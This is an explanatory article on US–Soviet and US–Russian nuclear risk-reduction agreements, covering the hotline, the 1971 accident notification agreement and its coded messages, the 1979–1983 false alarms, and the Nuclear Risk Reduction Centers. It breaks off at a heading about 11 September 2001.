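# US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements and centers for exchanging warning data to prevent accidental nuclear war

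## Why did two nuclear rivals start exchanging warnings?

Since 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have agreed to notify each other of missile launches, unexplained warning signals and nuclear accidents. These agreements are meant to prevent accidental nuclear war, a war started by a false warning, a technical fault, an unauthorized act or a misread event rather than by a decision to attack. They include agreements in 1971 to report accidents, in 1987 to set up a pair of message centers, in 1988 to announce missile launches, and in 2000 to create a joint center in Moscow, which never opened.

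These agreements and centers all address the same technical problem. Missile-warning systems sometimes report missiles that do not exist, and the people who read the reports have only minutes to find out whether a warning is false.

### How early warning works

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars and command posts that detect missile launches and report a possible attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, explains that the American system works in two steps. Satellites detect the infrared radiation of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then track the missile. The radars should find submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) within minutes and land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) several minutes later. Because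 the satellites detect heat and the radars detect reflected radio waves, something that triggers a false alarm from a satellite will probably not trigger one from a radar, so officers can check one against the other.

In 1980, US warning data went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, analyzed most of the data and passed it to the other three: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and ICBMs, the Pentagon's command center, and that center's alternate. When something odd appeared, the duty officers held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The next level was the "missile attack conference", which included the president.

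Hart and Goldwater counted 78 display conferences on possible threats in 1979 and 69 more in the first half of 1980, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four cases in those two years, or five by the count in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), reached the threat assessment level, and none went higher. Ambiguous signals were common because a sensor sensitive enough to detect every launch will also react to other sources of heat.

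The Soviet Union built the same two layers later and with more trouble. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, dates the first radar system to 1970 and says the satellites began full duty in 1982. The first satellites could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, so they looked sideways at the American missile fields to see a rising missile against black space.

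### Minutes to decide

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and an SLBM can take much less. Detecting an attack, checking the warning, holding the conferences and transmitting an order must all fit into that time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a decaying rocket body for an SLBM off Oregon. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a note in which William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, told him he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

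Moscow also had little time to react. Soviet radars alone gave perhaps 15 minutes' notice of an ICBM attack, and satellites extended that to about 30. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimated that Trident missiles fired from American submarines in the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than 10 minutes after radar first detected them.

Short flight times make a false alarm dangerous mainly because of launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles on a warning of attack, before the attacking warheads land. A country would do this because its missiles in fixed silos may not survive a first strike. But it then cannot wait for a nuclear explosion, the only unmistakable proof of an attack. Podvig points out that a warning can come only when the attack has already begun, so assessment and decision have to be almost automatic, and there may be little or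 no time to notice an error, let alone correct it.

It is hard to tell how far either side relied on launch on warning. According to the National Security Archive, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair holds that safeguards such as waiting for confirmation of an attack weakened once American planners adopted a "launch under attack" option in the late 1970s. Podvig is less alarmed about the Soviet side. The Soviet early-warning system never covered all possible launch areas, and he infers that commanders gave it a rather limited role.

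### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched ballistic missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars, which were all working, showed no sign of them. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon spotted anomalies within a minute, and a threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post still took off, though the president was not aboard.

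At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two SLBMs heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC sent its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's screens then showed ICBMs, and the Pentagon's showed SLBMs. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending an attack warning with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Officers recognized the error because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible sequence, and the command posts were receiving different figures. The false warning recurred on 6 June, when NORAD ran the same configuration to look for the fault. NORAD afterwards removed the missile count from its test message.

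The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was responsible for validating satellite warnings. His screens reported one American ICBM launch, then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles, and he took no action. He also distrusted the new satellites, according to Physics Today, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. They call this a guess, but it fits Podvig's statement that the satellite software could not handle reflections of the sun.

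Accounts of the American alarms differ in some details. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert in November 1979, whereas Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves in and preparing to launch. Another National Security Archive summary says that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Test software passed into the live display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce, so the popular story that someone loaded the wrong tape is a distortion. Accounts also differ on the date of the most famous episode, in which Brzezinski was woken at 3 a.m. with news of 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was about a minute from calling the president when a further call told him that other warning systems had detected no launches.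 The 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. They argued that people had corrected the equipment's failure. That seems fair for a quiet night in peacetime. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the 2012 account summarizes, objects that the same faults could have had worse consequences during a real crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

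An alarm in one country can also set off one in the other, which may see bombers starting their engines and take this as a warning sign. In 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert and set off a "chain reaction". One official would not assure them that this wouldn't happen. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained about the 1979 alarm.

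So each government had an interest in how the other handled its mistakes. Each also knew whether it had fired anything, which the other would badly need to know when a mistake occurred. But a denial would be hard to trust, because a government that really had attacked would deny it too.

### The hotline

The two governments had faced the problem well before these alarms. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to the first remedy. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that the crisis showed the two governments could not communicate effectively in moments of great danger. On 20 June 1963 they signed a memorandum setting up the Direct Communications Link, or hotline.

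The hotline began as a teletype link and was never a telephone. The State Department's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes teletype terminals at each end, a cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government agreed to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. A 1971 agreement added two satellite circuits and more terminals, and the link was upgraded again in 1984 and 1988. It now carries a secure form of email. In September 1976 the two sides also signed a protocol on urgent messages over the hotline, which may have stayed entirely secret until 2013.

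Washington used the hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the hotline was used again during the 1973 war. President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about hacking and the US election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

The hotline has no rule about when to use it. In the December 1962 paper proposing the link, the United States reserved it for emergencies in general terms and considered it neither necessary nor desirable to list the situations in advance. Leaders can therefore use it in any crisis, but they are also free to stay silent about a false alarm, a lost missile or a test launch. Miller notes that a hotline can carry threats as easily as reassurance. It also takes time to write a message, translate it at the other end and deliver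 it to a leader who may have only a few minutes to decide.

### Four kinds of measure

The later agreements add four different things to the bare channel.

The 1971 accord, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, requires each side to notify the other immediately if, for example, its warning system detects unidentified objects. This duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two, and the government that would have to report the event judges whether it could.

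A radar crew that knows in advance the date, launch area and impact area of a test can check what it detects against the announcement. This works only if the notice reaches the crew. Advance notice also cannot disprove a false alarm like the Soviet one in 1983, when the United States had no launch to announce.

In a warning-data exchange, each side sends the other processed reports of what its early-warning system has detected. This addresses the problem of the phantom attack more directly, because the receiving side can compare its own readings with those from a second set of instruments, though in the worst case those instruments belong to the suspected attacker.

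In a jointly staffed center, officers of both countries work in one room, where they can look at the reports together and question each other about a doubtful signal. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 are separate national offices rather than a joint center, one in each capital, and they send each other messages in an agreed format.

One agreement can combine several kinds of measures. The 1971 agreement also requires advance notice of certain launches, and the Moscow center was supposed to host an exchange of sensor reports. Statuses marked "January 2020" in the table come from the Russia Matters list from that month.

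| Date | Agreement | Kind of measure | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline memorandum, with upgrades in 1971, 1984 and 1988 | Channel only | Yes (January 2020) |
| September 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | Duty to report; advance notice of some launches | Yes (January 2020) |
| September 1976 | Protocol on urgent hotline messages | Procedure for the channel | Unclear |
| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Channel for notifications, through national offices | Yes (January 2020) |
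| 1988 | Notification of ICBM and SLBM launches | Advance notice, at least 24 hours ahead | Yes |
| 1989 | Notification of major strategic exercises | Advance notice of one exercise a year | Yes (January 2020) |
| September 1998 | Plan to share warning data | Exchange of sensor reports | A plan only, taken up in the agreement of June 2000 |
| New Year 2000 | Temporary joint center for the date change | Jointly staffed center; exchange of sensor reports | No, ended |
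| June 2000 | Joint Data Exchange Center, Moscow | Jointly staffed center; exchange of sensor reports | Signed, but the center never opened |

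## What did the 1971 agreement require, and was it used?

The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, or Accidents Measures Agreement, came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating limits on their missiles in these talks since November 1969. Both delegations raised accidental war in the early sessions, but they wanted different measures to address it.

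### From joint action to notification

On 30 April 1970 Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, reported what his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, wanted. According to an editors' note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), Semenov asked that the two sides take measures "jointly and individually" against accidental and unauthorized launches, and agree on what to do if one happened. He also wanted to reduce the chance of a third party starting a war between them through a "provocative attack". His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol.

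The obvious third party in 1970 was China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border the year before. Washington was wary of joint arrangements. A declassified US paper on the talks (National Security Archive, 1973) shows that the delegation, on instructions, revised Smith's statement of 12 May to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems". The reason is not given in the paper, but a joint arrangement against third-party attacks, unlike a duty to send messages, would have looked like an alliance against China.

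The delegations also briefly discussed launch on warning that month. The Americans cited Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who had told a Senate subcommittee that launching missiles on warning was a very dangerous strategy and that he hoped no administration would adopt it. Smith said this made the American position clear and that he would welcome a similar Soviet statement, according to an excerpt published by the National Security Archive. Semenov thanked him for the clarification. The final agreement has no rules on launch on warning, submarine patrols or third parties.

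Two working groups drafted the agreements, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline. They had settled the main issues by the summer of 1971, and the two governments signed both agreements in Washington on 30 September.

### What the articles require

In the text published by the U.S. Department of State, Article 1 commits each side to maintaining and improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary". Neither side has to tell the other what its safeguards are.

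Article 2 requires the two governments to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon is involved must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it does damage. This is the only part of the agreement that requires a government to act on a particular weapon. The rest covers safeguards, messages and careful behavior.

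Article 3, the most relevant to false alarms, requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Both duties apply only if the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war" between the two countries.

Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country. It sets no deadline for the notice and does not list what it must contain. The Soviet Union did not have to give notice of a test missile that came down on the Kamchatka peninsula, on its Pacific coast, because the missile never left Soviet territory.

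Article 5 requires each side, in other unexplained nuclear incidents, to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions. Either side may send or request information when it thinks this is warranted. Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages and lets the sender choose the channel for everything else. Article 7 provides for consultations on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments, but only "as mutually agreed". The agreement has no end date.

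### Who decides whether there is a risk?

Article 3 does not specify who decides whether an occurrence could create a risk of nuclear war, whereas Articles 1 and 5 explicitly leave matters to each government's own view. A lawyer could therefore argue that the test in Article 3 is objective, and that a government must give notice of a real risk even if it does not believe there is one.

In practice this makes little difference, because only the side that operates a radar knows what it has detected. The agreement provides for no inspectors, no shared logs and no body to rule on complaints, so neither side can find out whether the other has failed to report something it should have. The official American summary, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, describes the condition slightly more loosely, as notification "should a risk of nuclear war arise". A government could read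 that as excusing it from reporting any alarm that its officers cleared up in time.

Timing is another difficulty. The risk is plain while officers still think an attack may be under way, but a notice sent then would warn the suspected attacker that its opponent may be about to retaliate. Once the officers decide that the alarm is false, the risk has passed, and arguably so has the duty. Notice is therefore clearly due for only a few minutes, and that period shrinks as officers get faster at identifying false alarms.

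The words "unidentified objects" also leave a gap. Read literally, Article 3 does not cover a false attack warning generated by a computer. This happened in the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when command posts' screens showed missiles that no sensor had detected.

### Six coded messages

The two governments tried to make the duty easier to carry out. The Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body created in 1972 to deal with questions about the SALT agreements, agreed a protocol that both sides signed in Geneva on 30 September 1976. It took effect six months later. The protocol consists mainly of messages agreed in advance. Each is a code word and a number, and each side kept the full text that the number stood for. *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a U.S. Department of Defense paper written for President Carter's national security adviser,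 includes the protocol's text.

| Message | Situation | What the full text adds |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation | Details follow |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Request for urgent clarification; promise of more information |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | Request for urgent clarification; promise of more information |
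| ATOM 444 | A failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, whose path abroad the other side could misinterpret | Details follow |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the receiver's actions could be misinterpreted | Request for urgent clarification; promise of more information |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender's own actions could be misinterpreted | Details follow |

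Article 4 had covered only planned launches, but ATOM 444 covers a test missile that goes off course. More importantly, the protocol requires a government that receives ATOM 222, 333 or 555 to urgently send whatever appropriate information it has about the situation. The 1971 text allowed a government to ask a question but did not oblige the other to reply. However, the protocol kept the condition about a risk of nuclear war, and a sender could still choose another form of notification if it thought that more appropriate.

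The National Security Archive describes the protocol as an update to the hotline arrangements. According to its text, the protocol is a way of carrying out the Accidents Measures Agreement and remains in force for as long as that agreement does. It should therefore still apply, unless the two governments have amended or replaced it.

The codes saved the time needed to write and translate a message, but not the time needed to get it approved. Translating an incoming official message took about ten minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense paper. Every outgoing hotline message needed the president's approval, given directly or through the secretary of state, the secretary of defense or the national security adviser. The Pentagon's duty officer then had to call the White House Situation Room to confirm that the text was authentic and that the president had approved it. The paper estimates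 that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes if the president approved it during a "NUCFLASH" conference, the emergency telephone call for a possible nuclear incident. The Pentagon did not know how Soviet staff got a message from the Moscow terminal to Brezhnev, though experience suggested that they did it very quickly.

The commission returned to the agreement in June 1985 with a common understanding on nuclear terrorism. It is usually described as clarifying that the duties to notify and consult also apply when terrorists or another unauthorized group obtain or use a nuclear device. This matters because Article 2 refers to the party "whose nuclear weapon is involved", which fits poorly with a weapon that neither government controls. The understanding also addressed, to a small extent, Semenov's worry about third parties, but it required the two governments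 to talk rather than take the joint measures he had wanted.

### The alarms of autumn 1979

The codes had been in force for two and a half years when a radar raised an alarm on 3 October 1979. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* traces the alarm to Mount Hebo, Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski the same day that one of three West Coast radars had shown, "with high confidence", a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Odom thought the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have called a NUCFLASH conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered calling one but decided against it because no second radar confirmed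 the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

This alarm fits Article 3 best of all those known, because the radar had detected a real object, the decaying rocket body, and its operators did not know what it was. For a few minutes, Washington was arguably required to notify Moscow. Whether it did is unknown, but it seems unlikely, because the alarm never reached the conference at which a president was expected to approve such a message.

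On 9 November 1979, a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live display and caused a false alarm, which led to an angry exchange between the two governments. The American press reported the alarm on 11 November. In his report to Carter of 13 November, Secretary of State Vance (1979) wrote that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had visited that day with an oral message from Brezhnev. Some other American records date the visit to 14 November.

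Brezhnev wrote that "reports have been received" of a false signal of a nuclear attack, and that this was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He had also read that nobody had told Carter or his defense secretary, so the world could find itself on the brink without the American leadership knowing. He wrote that errors of this kind had to be excluded completely, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He did not mention the 1971 agreement, complain that Washington had failed to notify him, or ask for consultations under Article 7. But it is fairly clear that he had learned of the alarm from news reports and that no notice had come.

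American officials disagreed about the message's purpose. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called it the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. NATO was to decide in December whether to deploy new American missiles in Europe, and he feared that Moscow would use the incident to turn the public against them. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, saw no reason to reply, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin.

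Shulman thought the Soviet concern was reasonable. In a memorandum of 16 November, published by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans would not also worry if they heard of a similar alarm in the Soviet Union. He wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He also noted that the standing procedure did not provide for telling the secretary of state about an all-out attack. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and drafted a milder one, accepting that the concern was understandable, explaining that the press accounts were incomplete, and agreeing that there should be no errors in such matters.

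His draft was not used, partly because Vance approved the harsher version by mistake, according to the National Security Archive. Vance reportedly disliked that version but did not want to reopen the question. A State Department official below the rank of assistant secretary delivered it to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. The reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the Soviet embassy answered that the reply was unsatisfactory and that Moscow had raised the matter out of a "profound and natural concern", not to start a quarrel.

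NATO governments got a fuller and earlier explanation. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), sent on 28 November, instructed American diplomats to tell the allies what had gone wrong and how quickly the commands had recognized the error. It attributed the fighters' takeoff to an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that there was no earlier alert.

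The United States had a good case that Article 3 did not require notice in November, since its sensors had detected no objects and its officers had dismissed the warning within minutes. It had a weaker case under Article 5. American fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off for a reason that the Soviet Union could not see, and a government in that position is supposed to act so that the other does not misinterpret it. ATOM 666 was meant for a very similar situation. Still, Article 5 makes notice optional (a government "may" inform the other side), so sending nothing was probably not a breach.

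The June 1980 alarms led to a similar exchange. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, raised them with the American ambassador in Moscow, and Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them. Muskie answered that there had been no danger of war because people had to judge the false signals before any action could be taken. In both years the alarms led to talks between the two governments, but Moscow had to start them, and they began days after the event.

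### September 1983 and the loss of K-219

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. A notice would have been most useful to the Soviet Union itself, because the United States knew that it had launched none. Moscow could have used ATOM 222 to ask about the missiles, and the protocol obliged Washington to answer urgently. The condition in Article 3 was also easier to meet than in most cases, because relations were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

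It is unknown whether Moscow sent a notice. The alarm became public knowledge only in the 1990s, which suggests that it did not, though a secret message over the hotline might not have left a public trace. Moscow had reasons to keep quiet. Petrov had treated the warning as false from early on, so his superiors could argue that there had been no risk. Sending a notice would also have revealed to the Americans that the new satellites had a serious fault.

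Moscow did tell Washington about an accident on the submarine K-219. The submarine was on patrol north-east of Bermuda with nuclear-armed ballistic missiles when an explosion in a missile tube started a fire on 3 October 1986. By the usual account, the Soviet government informed the United States the next day and also announced the accident publicly, saying there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The submarine sank on 6 October.

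Whether Article 2 required notice depends on how one reads "a possible detonation." A fire beside nuclear warheads might well count, but if the Soviet assurance was correct, no detonation was possible and no notice was required. It is also unclear whether Moscow was acting under the 1971 agreement. Soviet leaders had other reasons to be open that week, since Mikhail Gorbachev was about to meet President Reagan in Reykjavik and the Soviet government had drawn worldwide criticism for being slow to admit the Chernobyl reactor accident that April.

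### Is a weak duty worth having?

Critics of the agreement can find plenty of support in these cases. No known false alarm led to a prompt notice. In the best documented case, the false alarm of November 1979, the leader who had not received a notice did not seem to regard this as a breach. Each government decides privately whether the duty to notify applies, and its rival cannot check that decision, so the agreement may give officials little reason to do anything they would not have done anyway.

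A stricter duty to notify would also have caused problems. If NORAD had told Moscow about each of its many display conferences on possible threats, a serious message could have been lost among the trivial ones, and Soviet planners would have learned a good deal about what confused American sensors. Some threshold was necessary, and in 1971 each side would have insisted on deciding for itself whether its own sensor readings met that threshold.

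The agreement also made it easier for a frightened government to ask a question. Without it, a message saying that unidentified objects had appeared on Soviet radar might look like a threat or a trick. Under the 1976 protocol, the same message had a number and an agreed meaning, and its sender had a right to an answer. The procedure has some value even if nobody ever used it, since it cost almost nothing to maintain. But it would help only a leader who wanted to ask and still had five minutes to do so.

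Compliance with Article 4, which requires notice of planned launches, is easier to verify because the other side's satellites and radars will normally detect a launch even if it was not announced. When the two governments set up their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, they agreed to send Article 4 notices through the centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol I to the Agreement*. Article 6 still makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages about unidentified objects.

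## What do the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do?

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988 as a pair of offices for exchanging messages between the United States and the Soviet Union. They grew out of a more ambitious plan from the early 1980s, when a group of American senators and scholars wanted officers from both countries to work through nuclear crises together. The two governments accepted only the part about exchanging messages.

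### The crisis centers nobody built

The plan grew out of concern that a third country might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, a danger Semenov had also raised in 1970. In 1981 Senator Sam Nunn asked the Strategic Air Command whether the United States could recognize a nuclear strike that another country had disguised as a Soviet one. The answer, according to Ury's *Beyond the Hotline* (1985), was not encouraging. Nunn then joined Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner in proposing a crisis control center.

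Nunn and Warner's working group published an interim report in 1983. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the group wanted centers that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. The two sides would use them to explain actions that the other might misread, stay in close contact if terrorists obtained a nuclear weapon, and discuss their nuclear doctrines and forces. All these exchanges would be voluntary. According to *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, former Pentagon official William Perry also endorsed a joint center, citing his own experience of a false warning from NORAD's computers.

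The fullest proposal for such centers came from William Ury and Richard Smoke at Harvard Law School. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned their study in 1982 and received it in the spring of 1984, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Study Group At Law School Drafts Plan To Deter War*. Ury and Smoke asked policymakers in Washington and Moscow what they would wish they had discussed with the other side before a serious crisis. Ury proposed a center in each capital, each staffed jointly by about a dozen American and a dozen Soviet officers. The two centers would be linked by telephone, computer and video conference.

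Ury illustrated the idea with a scenario he admitted was very unlikely. War breaks out in the Middle East, Soviet forces prepare to join in, and Washington puts its nuclear forces on alert. That night a nuclear explosion destroys downtown San Francisco. The Soviet leader uses the hotline to deny responsibility and tells his officers at the centers to help prove that the Soviet Union didn't do it. The officers at both centers question each other for hours and check the answers with their own armed forces and intelligence agencies.

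An obvious objection was that the Soviet officers could lie or spy, and Ury conceded that nothing could fully prevent this. However, the American delegation to the Standing Consultative Commission already checked Soviet information independently, and he thought people in the same room could challenge a doubtful statement more easily than people exchanging messages. This answers the concern about lying better than the one about spying, because the center would put a dozen Soviet officers in a room in Washington during a crisis, which the hotline did not.

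Another objection was that the hotline already existed. Blechman and Krepon (1986), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, largely agreed. They expected leaders in a crisis to rely on diplomats and the hotline, and thought the centers should pass on technical detail rather than try to settle the dispute itself. They also proposed replacing the mixed crews with separate national offices, though each might admit liaison officers from the other country's embassy under escort. They acknowledged that the centers could spread disinformation, leak intelligence and send mixed signals, but argued that any dealings between the two governments carried these risks and that professional staff could manage them.

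A joint center might also be too slow to help with a false alarm. Hours of discussion would be useless if a radar had just reported missiles that would land in 15 minutes. Even the most ambitious plan was therefore better suited to a mysterious explosion like the one in San Francisco, after which the leaders could use those hours to work out whose bomb it was.

In June 1984 the Senate voted 82 to 0 to urge President Reagan to negotiate such centers, according to *Beyond the Hotline*, a Los Angeles Times review of Ury's book. The agreement that followed was much narrower. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had cut the plan down to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations. But according to CIA reports cited by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American delegation suggested various roles for the centers, including notices of military exercises, and the Soviet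 delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. These reports make the suspicion less likely to be right, but the American suggestions may still have fallen well short of what Nunn and Warner wanted.

### What the two governments signed

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to explore the idea at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Experts met twice in 1986, and the formal negotiations took three days in January and May 1987. Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement at the White House on 15 September. At the ceremony, Reagan called it the first new direct channel between the two capitals since the hotline (White House, 1987).

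The *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, published by the State Department, has seven short articles. Each government sets up a center in its own capital, controls it, and staffs it as it sees fit. The agreement doesn't give either side the right to place officers in the other's center. Representatives of the two centers must meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working. The agreement has no end date, but either side can leave with 12 months' notice.

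Protocol I lists what the centers must transmit. In 1987 the list included only notices of missile launches under Article 4 of the 1971 agreement and under a 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea. The two governments can add to the list as they reach new agreements, and within a year they had added notices under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, and under the launch notification agreement of 1988.

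Protocol I also requires the two sides to agree on the content and format of each kind of notice, and keeps the messages confidential unless they agree otherwise. Its Article 3 allows either side to send other messages "as a display of good will" and to build confidence. This provision is all that remains of the wide-ranging exchanges Nunn and Warner proposed. The agreement does not require either side to send or answer goodwill messages.

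Protocol II describes the equipment. The centers exchanged faxes over two satellite circuits, one through Intelsat and one through the Soviet Statsionar system. A microprocessor scrambled each message by combining it with random data from a floppy disk. Each government gave the other its key material through its embassy. Operators coordinated transmissions over a typed link called an "orderwire", and a printer recorded what they wrote. Both sides used the same model of fax machine, which the United States supplied and the Soviet Union paid for.

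Reagan set out the American center's role in National Security Decision Directive 301, issued in February 1988. The center would not replace existing channels to Moscow and would have no role in crisis management (White House, 1988). The directive placed it in the State Department, under a director with the rank of assistant secretary. The State Department would appoint a staff director to run it from day to day, with a deputy from the Pentagon. The first director, H. Allen Holmes, kept his existing job as assistant secretary for politico-military affairs (White House, 22 March 1988). The Soviet government put its center in the Ministry of Defense, so each message passes between a diplomatic office and a military one.

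### How a notice gets through

The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how the United States sends a required notice, such as one announcing a planned Air Force ICBM test. The responsible agency drafts the notice, usually electronically, and sends it to the center. A watch officer proofreads it and checks that it follows the agreed format and satisfies the treaty. After other staff review it, the center transmits it within the period that the treaty or the drafting agency has set.

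Each type of notice follows an agreed format with a fixed layout and standard wording, so the drafter only has to supply the details. The format also makes translation easier, because the translator already knows most of the text, and a computer can sometimes translate it. The American center always sends in English and the Russian center in Russian, and the receiver translates. This saves the sender time and makes the receiver responsible for getting the meaning right.

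Neither protocol requires a formal acknowledgement. Under the 1987 arrangements, operators could use the orderwire to coordinate before a message was sent and received, and presumably to report a missing or unreadable fax.

When a notice arrives from Moscow, a watch officer in Washington translates it and sends it to the military, intelligence and arms control offices that need it, over the State Department's message system and other government networks. Officers handle the most urgent messages first. If a notice can't wait for electronic delivery, they telephone the military and intelligence agencies, over a secure line if necessary. This call matters most for preventing a false alarm, because a radar crew needs to know about a missile test before the missile appears on radar.

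Much less is publicly known about how the Russian center passes on American notices.

### Staff and traffic

The two centers exchanged their first message at the American center's opening on 22 March 1988 and began regular work on 1 April. The first American treaty notice followed on 6 April, and the first Soviet one arrived on 2 June. By the end of the year, the centers had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), and almost all of them concerned the INF Treaty.

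Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the American center in three eight-hour shifts, and one officer on duty must be qualified in Russian. In 2023 TIME found a handful of officers working in a windowless room on the State Department's fifth floor. The center had two backup sites, and its lines to Russia ran through satellites and undersea cables. The American and Russian staff exchange a test message every two hours.

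The American center does more than exchange messages with Moscow. It began handling messages for a European security network in 1991 and for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In 2022 it sent and received about 5,000 notices, according to figures its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov. About half came from other governments under two European agreements on conventional forces, and about two-fifths were exchanged with Russia under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons.

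| Year | New START notices from Russia | New START notices to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

These notices covered missile launches, bomber flights, inspections, and the production and destruction of weapons. They gave each side a running account of the other's forces, which could make an unexpected movement easier to interpret, but most had little to do with preventing a false alarm on a given day.

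### The message of 11 September 2001

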